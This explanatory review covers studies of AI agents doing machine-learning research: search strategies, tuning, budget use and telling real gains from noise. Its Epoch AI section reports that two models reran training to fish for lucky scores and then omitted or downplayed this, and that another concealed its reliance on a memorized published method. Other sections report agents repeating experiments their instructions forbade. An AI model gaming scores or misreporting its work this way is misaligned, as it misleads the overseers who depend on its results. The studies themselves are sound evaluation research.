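Chandran and colleagues ran the loop for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. One agent worked on finding books a customer might buy next, and ran more than 60 experiments that each took 9 to 19 hours on several GPUs. The other worked on sorting books into groups, and ran more than 150 experiments that each took 6 to 52 minutes on one GPU. A recommendation experiment cost about 760 times as much as a grouping experiment.

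Both agents repeated experiments that had already failed. The grouping agent tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although its instruction file listed this as a cause of overfitting and included an instruction not to try it again. It justified the repeats by arguing that the circumstances had changed. The recommendation agent used about five experiments on configurations already recorded as failures. If those ran in full, they took between 45 and 95 hours.

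Au and colleagues' list worked well, but the written warning failed here, likely in part because it concerned a different kind of fact. An option that the installed library rejects will fail every time, whereas the right length of training can depend on the model and the data. An agent can therefore always find a reason to test the length again, and occasionally the reason will be good. Chandran and colleagues don't say whether any of the six repeats was worth running.

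The agents were also slow to abandon approaches that had stopped producing gains. The grouping agent ran five experiments in a row on an earlier architecture, and the results varied by no more than ±0.008. It ran another ten on an extra training objective that had almost no effect. According to Chandran and colleagues, the agents gave no more thought to a 15-hour run on several GPUs than to a 30-minute test.

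Chandran and colleagues gave the recommendation agent a critic, a second model that reads the history and suggests a new direction when the best score has hardly moved for five experiments. A Chinese press account, 科技行者's *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026), describes the critic's most successful intervention. The agent had spent five experiments combining compressed features without progress, and the critic told it to represent which books customers buy together. Within three experiments, the share of cases in which six recommendations included the customer's next purchase rose from 5.48% to 5.98%.

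That is one episode, and nobody ran the same campaign without the critic. Chandran and colleagues' other evidence consists mostly of incidents they counted in their own projects, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

### Does a broader search do better?

Agents that get stuck on one approach could be made to try more varied ones. Zou and colleagues tested whether this helps in the latest version of FML-bench. Each of six agents attempted 18 machine-learning research tasks three times, for 324 attempts in total. All of them used GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps per attempt. A step is one execution of the task's validation command, so a crash uses up as much of this budget as a full training run.

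| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement | Pairwise comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal of past results | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| Autoresearch | Hill-climbing from one current version | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best working solution | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolution of several separate populations of programs | 0.151 | 52.8% |
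| AI Scientist v1 | A list of ideas made at the start, each developed separately | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 28.4% |

The improvements are measured on a scale where 1 is usually the difference between the worst and best possible scores. The win rates include comparisons with a seventh agent that Zou and colleagues built later.

Zou and colleagues measured how broadly an agent searched by giving each working version of its code to GraphCodeBERT, a model that converts a program into a list of numbers. Programs with similar structure get similar numbers, so each version can be treated as a point and the agent's search as a path through those points. The table shows four measures of that path and the rank correlation of each with the final improvement. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two were unrelated.

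| Measure | What it captures | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Average distance of the versions from their centre | +0.094 | 0.091 |
| Reach | Greatest distance from the original code | +0.115 | 0.039 |
| Uniqueness | Number of distinct groups of solutions per working step | +0.012 | 0.82 |
| Effective dimension | Whether changes go in many directions (high) or few (low) | −0.140 | 0.011 |

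The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was essentially unrelated to its success. OpenEvolve had the highest uniqueness of all six agents, but it stayed closest to the original code and finished fourth. The two leading agents moved further from the original code, in relatively few directions.

Zou and colleagues conclude that searching far from the starting point in a focused way helps, but the evidence is weak. They tested twelve measures, and neither reach nor effective dimension remains significant after the usual correction for that many tests. Both also lose significance when the tasks are divided into two groups of nine. Early progress was a much stronger predictor, although this is partly true by definition, since an early gain also counts towards the final score.

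Hill-climbing worked well when improvements were easy to find. On the nine tasks where the agents found them easily, autoresearch did best, averaging 0.349. On the nine harder tasks, it averaged 0.035 and beat only one of the other six agents. Zou and colleagues used the agents' own results to decide which tasks were easy, so the grouping is not fully independent of the results it is used to explain.

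They then built AdaptiveSearch, which starts as a hill-climber. If its best score has barely risen for 50 steps, it starts up to three branches from its best earlier versions, each of which must begin with a different kind of method. It averaged 0.208 over all tasks, ranking first on the harder group with 0.071 and a close second on the easier one. Its lead is small, and its designers set some of its thresholds using data from earlier attempts at the same tasks. The result is still reasonable evidence for searching narrowly until progress stops and then broadening, which is roughly what Amazon's critic was meant to achieve. But when runs take 9 to 19 hours, an agent can't wait 50 experiments before broadening its search.

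### An earlier result in favour of breadth

Zou and colleagues came to a different conclusion in an earlier FML-bench paper, first posted in October 2025. They compared the original AI Scientist, AIDE and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on eight tasks. The AI Scientist explored most broadly, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro it had the best result on four tasks. Diversity, defined the same way as spread in the later paper, correlated positively with performance on five tasks, although not all of those correlations were statistically significant.

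That comparison did not isolate the effect of breadth. The AI Scientist completed all of its 100 steps, while AIDE completed 54% or 69% depending on the model, and Claude Code completed 7%. An agent that stops after seven steps has little chance to explore or to find a good solution, so breadth would correlate with solution quality even if it had no benefit. Claude Code also used a different model from the other two.

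In the later study, the original AI Scientist tied for last place on average improvement. This result deserves more weight because every agent had the same model and the same number of steps.

### The search rule or the ideas?

An agent with a good rule for choosing which branch to continue can still fail to make progress if the model keeps proposing poor edits. In experiments by Toledo and colleagues in 2025, changing only AIDE's search rule made little difference, which suggested that the edits were the main limit.

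AIRA, the tree-search agent from that work, later finished at the bottom of FML-bench. This suggests that a more sophisticated selection rule helps little by itself. Zou and colleagues tested every agent without some of its components, so the ranking may not reflect how well the complete agent performs.

Au and colleagues also used a new selection rule, Thompson sampling, to deal with dead ends. The agent estimates how good each branch is as a range that starts wide and narrows as results come in. It draws a random value from each range and continues the branch with the highest draw. Branches that keep failing therefore get fewer turns, while branches with few results still get a chance. If the same error keeps recurring, the agent returns to the point where it first appeared and chooses again.

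The new rule reduced the number of attempts with no valid result from 33 to 15 out of 90, compared with a version of AIDE that wrote 20 initial drafts instead of the usual 5. Ordinary AIDE had only 17 such failures, so the full set of changes prevented just two. The new rule raised the average score on three competitions and lowered it on five, compared with the 20-draft version.

Au and colleagues also added the rule to another agent, MLEvolve, without changing anything else. Scores rose on five competitions and fell on three, but most differences were within the margin of error. By contrast, AIDE's shared list of bugs had eliminated all 17 failures.

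Their explanation is that language models often write nearly the same program again, so a search tree with many branches can be "wide only on paper". If the branches contain almost the same code, the agent's choice of which one to continue matters little. This fits Toledo and colleagues' finding and the weak benefit of breadth in FML-bench, where an agent could explore widely without finding better ideas.

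### Too much tuning or too little?

Researchers criticize agents both for doing little except adjusting settings and for failing to tune their models. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Agentic Scientist* that short-sighted hill-climbing can reduce an agent to a flexible hyperparameter optimizer, and older models in Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal relied heavily on sweeps. But Au and colleagues found that AIDE often stopped without systematic tuning even when it had plenty of time left.

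They tried two ways to make it tune more. First, they instructed it to establish a good baseline, run a few trials that used little compute to find the settings that matter, and then concentrate on those. Second, they changed the scores that AIDE uses to choose which solution to improve. A separate model graded the tuning in each script from 0 to 3. Poor tuning lowered a solution's score throughout the search, while thorough tuning raised it only late in the search, so that the agent would explore first.

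Scores rose on seven of nine competitions, by as much as 0.388, but most of the largest gains seem to come from fewer attempts failing. In the competition with the 0.388 gain, six of AIDE's ten original attempts were valid and averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, and adding 0.388 brings it back to 0.969. The same calculation reproduces the gains on three other competitions almost exactly. On two more, it leaves about 0.03 of the improvement unexplained, which could be due to better tuning.

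ML-Master gained almost nothing from the instruction, and its scores often fell when Au and colleagues combined both methods. Its own prompt already included an instruction to tune in every draft. The new instruction also steered it towards functions that crashed with the installed libraries, and in one attempt it failed the same way twelve times in a row.

These results mostly resolve the conflict, because how much an agent tunes depends heavily on its prompt and on what it is allowed to change. AIDE's drafting prompt did not require tuning, while ML-Master's did. At Amazon, the grouping agent could change only settings and model architecture, so it had few alternatives to sweeps. In FML-bench, agents could rewrite the method, and most of their edits did so. One annotator classified a sample of 1,620 edits, and for all six agents the most common kind changed the learning procedure, such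 as its loss function or optimizer.

Whether more tuning helps depends on how much has already been done. Amazon's engineers had spent four weeks on the recommendation system and reached 3.79% before the agent started. According to 科技行者, an agent that could only adjust settings got 3.73%, while one that could rewrite the code reached 6.90%. The first agent evidently had little left to gain from the old settings. The second also had the critic and another model that repaired its code, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the freedom to rewrite.

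When tuning is worthwhile, an agent is often a poor way to pick the values. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* compared nine methods on Karpathy's task, each with 24 hours of GPU time and three repeats. The starting configuration scored about 0.991 on a measure of how well the trained model predicts text, where lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Final score | Trials that ran out of memory |
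|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| TPE, a classical optimizer | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES, a classical optimizer, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The agent that could change only the settings searched far too narrowly. With every setting rescaled from 0 to 1, its consecutive trials were an average distance of 0.057 apart, compared with 0.413 for TPE. It avoided nearly all crashes but hardly improved on its starting point. Random search did better even though more than half of its trials crashed.

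The gap almost disappeared with a stronger model and access to the code. Opus finished 0.0002 behind TPE, much less than the variation between repeats, so the two were effectively equal. None of the agents could use tools or look anything up, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, whereas a current research agent would have tools, search and reasoning.

The best result came from combining the two approaches. CMA-ES tracks a promising region of settings and moves it as results arrive. On 30% of trials, the language model received this information and could replace the optimizer's proposal with its own. The model could add knowledge the optimizer lacked, such as which batch sizes suit the hardware. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials instead, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost back to the starting point.

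An agent could therefore decide which settings are worth sweeping and leave most of the values to an optimizer. The agent would still have to recognise when to stop. Amazon's grouping agent tried four values of one training weight and got results within 0.01 of each other, so trying a fifth was unlikely to change what it should do next.

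## Do agents drop failing approaches in time and use the budget they have?

Pakhomov and colleagues' agents kept running jobs after their results had settled the question, and Amazon's agents kept tuning designs that had stopped improving. On more open-ended research, agents have also given up promising ideas after one weak test. The most detailed evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

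### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation. The agent works on the same question as a human team but doesn't see the team's paper, so it cannot look up the answer. The people who grade its work have already spent months on the problem. Both human teams had submitted their papers to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

The first paper, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, examines whether a language model's persona can be treated as a position in a space of traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The agent had to find a way to shift chosen traits, then test whether they could be adjusted independently and whether a shift affected a behaviour the agent had not trained directly.

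The second paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, concerns TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data without retraining for each new table. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples it received. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly. The agent did not have the correct answers for the new data, and its method had to use something specific to models of this kind.

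Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 in credits for running the model, separate GPU credits, full web access, and a deadline of 120 hours. Both submitted drafts that their own AI reviewer still rejected, so Kirgis and colleagues gave them another 24 hours, for a total of six days. The agents could check their spending and remaining time at any time.

The agents handled the engineering almost entirely by themselves, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. The human authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But on a six-point scale, the finished persona paper received a 2 ("reject") and the finished TabPFN paper a 1 ("strong reject").

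### Five hours and fourteen hours

Agents in earlier pilots had committed to an approach too soon. Kirgis and colleagues therefore barred the agents from writing the paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough, but this did not solve the problem.

The persona agent clearly converged prematurely. It planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods, but after a quick test of the first gave some basic positive results, it disregarded the other two and ended its exploration after five hours.

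The agent gave up its most ambitious claim just as quickly. It had hoped to show that shifting a trait would also change behaviour it had not trained, but an early test found no effect. It then spent much of its compute confirming the negative result on models of several sizes, at about seven GPU-hours per seed. A later comparison with a rival method, on three GPUs and with equal training budgets, overturned the paper's main claim. During the 24-hour extension, the agent chose a new method and tested it for nine hours on three GPUs, but that method also failed.

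The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It decided to write a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offer no advantage for detecting harmful changes. It kept this conclusion through ten rounds of review and revision, each of which ended in a "weak reject".

### How weak tests favour weak ideas

According to Kirgis and colleagues, the agents tested their boldest hypothesis first, on small or artificial datasets, then rejected it and moved on to a less ambitious one. Repeating this process tends to leave them with their least interesting idea.

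Suppose an agent has three ideas that would all work, and it keeps the first one that passes a small test. The test detects the boldest idea's effect only 20% of the time, because that idea makes the most demanding claim. It detects the second idea's effect 40% of the time and the most modest idea's 80%.

| Idea, in the order tested | Chance of passing its own test | Chance that the agent keeps it |
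|---|---|---|
| Boldest | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 40% | 32% |
| Most modest | 80% | 38% |
| None of the three | n/a | 10% |

The agent is most likely to end up with the modest idea, although the boldest was just as correct. If the tests detected every effect 90% of the time, it would keep the boldest idea 90% of the time. Starting with the boldest idea is therefore reasonable, and it leaves the most time to develop that idea if it works. The mistake is to treat a failed small test as proof that the idea is wrong. Weak tests are especially unlikely to overturn a claim that nothing works, because every failure to detect an effect seems to support it.

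The reviews suggest that the agent in the persona project may have dropped its main claim because its test was too weak. David Africa, one of the paper's authors, attributed the agent's failure to produce harmful behaviour largely to its small, hand-written training sets, since such behaviour is hard to produce even in good conditions.

The TabPFN project is a less clear case. Nguyen wrote that the internal signals the agent had rejected do not work in his own experience either, so the agent was probably right to drop them. He objected to the agent then concluding from a few failed signals that no signal could work, which he called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent could have used its remaining time to look for other signals or try a different kind of detector.

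It did propose one detector, which used only the model's predictions. The detector beat two published methods on artificial changes to the data but did much worse on real changes, and Nguyen considered it nearly identical to earlier work.

### Repairing an approach or replacing it

An agent can backtrack locally, by rerunning an experiment, adding a check or withdrawing one claim, or it can abandon its whole approach and return to exploration. Kirgis and colleagues saw plenty of local backtracking. For example, when a test on a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. But neither agent abandoned its whole approach and returned to exploration.

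The agents had good reason to consider a different approach. Across fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same problems the human graders later did. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Africa observed that the persona agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

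One cause was that the reviews listed serious and minor flaws together, and the agents gave them similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in the most lenient of their outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The rejections were an imperfect signal too, because the AI reviewer rejected every paper it was given, and nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

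The scaffold allowed either agent to restart by giving the original question to a subagent that had no information about the failed attempts, and both agents routinely used subagents for other work. The persona agent's nine-hour bet was the closest either came to changing course, but it happened on the last day of the project.

### Too much left over, or nothing left

Both Opus 4.8 agents left most of their model credits unspent. The persona agent used just over a third, and the TabPFN agent used about 40% and had about $1,770 left. One of the agents declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer.

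Stopping early is sensible when no remaining experiment is worth the compute, but these agents stopped with papers that failed their own standard and ideas they had barely tested. They could have used the leftover budget to run larger tests of the ideas they rejected on the first day.

Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour. Models learn from the writing of humans, who have time for little more than finishing touches when a deadline is a few hours away. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in that period. They found a similar problem in PostTrainBench, a benchmark where agents train small language models within a time limit. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early.

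They then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and this agent made the opposite mistake. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying different hypotheses, and started testing a candidate at larger scale only after most of its credits were gone. The few hundred dollars left for writing the paper paid for only a couple of drafts.

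The scaffolds probably explain part of this difference. Codex ran inside a loop that restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so it could not leave most of its credits unspent as the Opus agents had. It also ran in a mode that coordinates several agents at once, which uses credits faster. The loop did not make the agent spread its spending over six days or reserve money for the final experiments.

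### How much the case studies can support

The evidence comes from five attempts: two pilots without reasoning, the two main projects and the repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that two papers cannot represent all AI research. They give some weight to a different model failing in similar ways in a different scaffold. The repeat went better in one respect, because its agent found and used a dataset with real changes, while the Opus agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

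The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they released the reviews so that others could check. The AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF, offers some independent support. It also objected to the hand-picked traits and to broad conclusions from a few failed tests, although its verdicts were milder.

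A fault in OpenClaw also crashed the session 14 times in the TabPFN project and five times in the persona project, and the agent lost some of its accumulated context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this changed the outcome, since the two agents failed in the same ways despite the different number of crashes. But with one attempt at each question, the comparison can't rule out that the crashes made both agents worse at reconsidering earlier decisions.

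The task may have encouraged the negative papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had found no worthwhile answer. That could explain why the TabPFN agent wrote up its failures, but not why it stopped looking for alternatives with more than 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher might have restarted much earlier, but no human worked under the same conditions for comparison.

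The human teams had also spent far more time and GPU-hours on their papers. Kirgis and colleagues answer that they gave each agent only one question from the paper, that they set the budgets using the human teams' estimates, and that neither agent used all its resources. The graders complained mainly about which experiments the agents chose, and rarely about how many they ran.

Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. Their collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to revise an early belief. More capable models released since then, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, might make better choices.

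### Waiting for a dead job

*ResearchGym* (February 2026) gave agents the code from five recent papers, with each paper's new method removed, and had them try to beat the remaining baselines. An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 in model credits per attempt. It beat the strongest baseline in one of the 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the original paper's method.

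Scores usually stopped rising after about nine hours. Resuming the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results, and the agent spent much of the extra time on retries.

Its ideas also varied little. In more than 20 attempts at a task on learning new skills without forgetting old ones, every method combined the same two ingredients: small add-on weights and a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most for earlier skills. The methods had different names but were nearly interchangeable. The paper describes a general pattern in which an agent finds the first approach that runs, often one suggested by the baseline code, and keeps patching it. When results are poor, the agent blames the settings or the length of training before questioning the approach.

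In a separate test, the agent was given the central idea of the missing method and still failed to beat the baselines. On a reinforcement-learning task, it understood the idea, which was to generate artificial experience for training, but its generator never produced any data. The log showed zero artificial examples at every check, yet the agent kept predicting that results would improve. Its final score was about a fiftieth of the baseline's.

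The creators conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do, but their results suggest that ideas may matter too. With the hint, the agent averaged 53% of the original methods' scores, compared with 39% across its ordinary attempts. The difference could be due to luck, because the agent made only one hinted attempt per task.

Poor monitoring of jobs wasted a lot of time. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log stopped changing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the model checked the log six times and saw the same time stamp and file size. It noticed that the log was stuck but decided that the output was probably being held in memory.

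The GPT-5 agent made the opposite choice when it had a tool for running jobs in parallel. It started three training jobs, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes, without evidence that they had failed. The attempt scored zero. In both cases the agent acted on a guess about why the log was empty, when a short test run or regular status messages would have shown whether training was progressing.

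The creators also saw agents start long runs before checking that the code worked, and run out of time for grading and fair comparisons. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex debugged better than Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and scored higher on average, but the two had similar weaknesses. These models are now several generations old. The later case studies suggest that agents have become much better at the engineering but still commit early to one approach.

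### Would more compute help?

Larger budgets should help agents little if they use them badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* with a system called ResearchArena. Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5 each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference.

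The researchers inspected the code and results behind every paper. They counted a paper as underpowered if its experiments were too limited for its question, such as when it used one small dataset or a single seed. They also recorded when an agent left out baselines or tests it had planned.

| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Total time per paper | Underpowered papers | Papers that departed from the plan |
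|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10.6 | 13.0 hours | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Codex | 5.7 | 6.8 hours | 41.0% | 20.5% |
| Kimi Code | 13.2 | 4.1 hours | 82.1% | 33.3% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time, which probably explains why it often failed to carry out its plans. Codex planned few experiments and often presented its papers as pilot studies, which kept its plans achievable but produced little evidence.

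Zhang and colleagues then gave Codex faster H100 GPUs and had it repeat the eight topics that needed a GPU. Its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that the agent's experimental design was the bottleneck, not compute.

This is good evidence that faster hardware alone did not help Codex. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because Codex planned the fewest experiments of the three and so had the least use for extra capacity. An agent that planned larger experiments might have gained more. The scores also came from AI reviewers, and a difference of 0.25 over 24 papers may well be due to chance.

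Results for more recent models are mixed. In *RSIGym*, from October 2026, agents tried to improve a small open model on five benchmarks by changing its training data, its training settings and the program that runs it. They had $500 per benchmark, or $2,500 in total, for their experiments. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score they closed, averaged over the benchmarks.

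| Agent | Spent | Share of budget | Time, including final test | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $1,910 | 76.4% | 44.9 hours | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2,084 | 83.3% | 32.0 hours | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1,096 | 43.8% | 39.2 hours | 43.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1,343 | 53.7% | 19.3 hours | 40.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $862 | 34.5% | 17.6 hours | 33.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $162 | 6.5% | 16.0 hours | 20.8% |

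Across all six agents, those that spent more generally ranked higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between spending and results. The paper says that spending does not explain the ranking, which is true of the top four: Opus 5 beat Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek beat Astra, each while spending less. Six agents are too few to settle whether spending affects results, and a more thorough agent might both spend more and choose better.

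The GPT agents chose to stop early, as no time limit ended their work. GPT-6 Sol submitted its systems for two of the benchmarks without completing any test of them during development. It left 93% of its budget unused and clearly should have used some of it for those tests.

Doubling the budget had little consistent effect. Opus 5 and Astra repeated two benchmarks with $1,000 each. Three of the four scores rose, but two of those gains were under three percentage points. The fourth, Opus 5's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks, fell by six points, although the agent spent $869, up from $440. Neither agent used its whole budget. Each result comes from a single attempt, so these four comparisons cannot show whether larger budgets help on average.

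The agents in *RSIGym* sometimes backed away from a failing approach. When heavier training lowered the small model's score, Opus 5 trained it less and went back to fixing the program around it. This worked well, and Opus 5 got the best result on the command-line benchmark.

Opus 5 was slower to change its approach in another attempt, where it could alter only the training data and had no internet access. It increased the data from 45 examples to 1,691, but the versions it tested still scored between 3.4% and 5.6%. It eventually found that its data format was training the model to skip its reasoning. A version with the corrected format scored 10.1% in the agent's own test but 7.9% in the final one, below the 10.5% the model had scored before any training. By then the agent had spent $469 of its $500 budget.

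## Can agents tell a real improvement from noise?

In *RSIGym*, Opus 5's last version of the small model scored higher on the agent's own test than on the final test. Some gap is normal, because the seed affects every score and each test includes only a sample of the possible questions. When a score rises, the agent has to judge whether its change worked or whether the old code could have scored as well if run again.

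Averaging repeated runs helps agents tell a real improvement from noise, but on a fixed compute budget, each repeat replaces a run that could have tested a new idea.

### What certainty costs

The uncertainty of an average, called its standard error, shrinks slowly as runs accumulate:

standard error = standard deviation of single runs ÷ √(number of runs)

Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. The table shows roughly how many runs an agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that a method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across repeated runs.

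| Real gain | Runs of each method | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 0.25 points | 63 | 126 |

If each run takes an hour on one GPU, confirming the smallest gain takes more than five days.

Repeating an experiment many times is practical when each run is very short. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a report on agents that try to minimize the training time of a small image classifier, scores each solution over 200 runs. This reduces the standard error to about 7% of the standard deviation between single runs. Amazon's recommendation experiments took at least nine hours each, so running one design 200 times in sequence would take at least 75 days.

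Some organisers require repeated runs. Prime Intellect had agents look for ways to train a language model in fewer steps, and a record counted only if the average loss was below 3.28 by a statistically significant margin. This kind of rule prevents an agent from claiming a lucky run as a record, but the agent still has to spend compute on the repeats.

Agents can also repeat experiments too many times, as they did on the ComputeWise task that required 95% confidence. Human experts often start by running the baseline a few times, which shows how large a difference has to be before it can be distinguished from noise.

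### How the best of many runs misleads

Suppose an agent runs one method 20 times, changing only the seed, and reports the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best score will be about 0.93 points above the method's true average. This false gain grows with the number of runs, from 0.58 points with five runs to 1.25 with 100.

If a hill-climbing agent tries 20 different changes that have no effect and tests each one once, it will still keep two or three of them on average. Its best recorded score will rise even though the method is no better.

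A lucky record also makes real improvements harder to recognise. If the record is 0.93 points too high, a change that truly adds 0.5 points has about a one-in-five chance of beating it in a single run, so the hill-climber will probably discard the change. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied also dropped ideas on weak evidence, though their main problem was that the tests were too small.

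It doesn't follow that an agent should repeat everything. Suppose it has 20 runs, and its ideas differ in real quality by as much as single runs differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points for each. The average idea adds nothing. The agent picks the idea with the best average score:

| How the agent uses 20 runs | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas, one run each | 1.32 points | 0.66 points |
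| 10 ideas, two runs each | 0.94 points | 0.63 points |
| 5 ideas, four runs each | 0.65 points | 0.52 points |

Testing every idea once gives the best winner on average, but half of the winner's apparent gain is luck. If the ideas' true gains varied half as much, testing ten ideas twice each would be slightly better. In both cases, repeat runs are most useful after the agent has picked a winner. Four new runs of the winner would use a fifth more compute and give an estimate with a standard error of 0.25 points, provided the agent excludes the run that made it the winner.

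### An attempt to match a human invention

The research group Epoch AI ran into this problem when it tested whether agents could invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval, which compares an agent's invention with one that human researchers published recently and that the model has never seen.

The hidden human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026). It is used in post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned from a large body of text. In reinforcement learning on maths or code, a model usually gets a single number for each attempt, which gives it little information about what went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message or a judge's comments, so the model can teach itself from its mistakes.

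Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. Without internet access, each agent had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

Owen and Bye report that Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the baseline, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying older methods it had access to.

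On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar amounts of elapsed time. Suppose, for example, that a baseline scores 60 after ten hours. A new method scores 62 after the same number of training steps, but those steps take 15 hours, and after ten hours it scores only 61. Half of its advantage came from the extra time, which the baseline could have used too.

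The 15% also covers only the part of Sol's method within the task's scope, so slower training may not explain the whole drop. Even so, an agent that compares methods only at equal numbers of steps can mistake the effect of extra compute for that of a better idea.

### Rerunning for luck

When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training jobs. As in the example with 20 seeds, this gave a useless method more chances to get a high score.

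In the transcripts, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, but ran them anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, while Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the task was meant to reward. They leave open how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The transcripts show that both models had recognised the problem, so they probably didn't just misunderstand the statistics. It is harder to tell whether either model meant to deceive its readers.

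Measuring chance variation requires repeated runs of the same method, and the agents had already spent compute on such runs. Averaging the scores would also have given a fairer picture of whether the method worked, but the agents used the reruns to look for a high score.

Both write-ups also overstated how novel the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged earlier work that the models had drawn on, as their reasoning showed. People had to check each result before they could tell what the agents had found. If an agent's reports need this much checking, people spend some of the labour it saves on review, and any later experiment that builds on a false gain wastes compute.

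### Models that already knew the method

The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished its write-up. Their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Their attempts were therefore more a test of getting a known method to work than of inventing one.

Astra got the highest score of any model, using a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name during the attempt. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory.

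Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. SDPO had worked for its inventors, so the negative results were most likely due to a bug, poor settings or bad luck. A researcher who knew about that earlier success would have had good reason to check for these problems before rejecting the method.

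Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper, but the model still did not match the paper's result. Together, the follow-ups suggest that even with a good idea, these agents have trouble implementing it and interpreting disappointing first scores. This evidence all concerns one human method, and another might be easier or harder to rediscover.

### Did Anthropic's safeguards hold Fable 5 back?

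Fable 5's result is harder to interpret because Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with safeguards that limited its effectiveness at AI development. The company wanted to prevent the model from improving itself. Researchers objected, and Futurism reported that Anthropic adjusted the policy within days.

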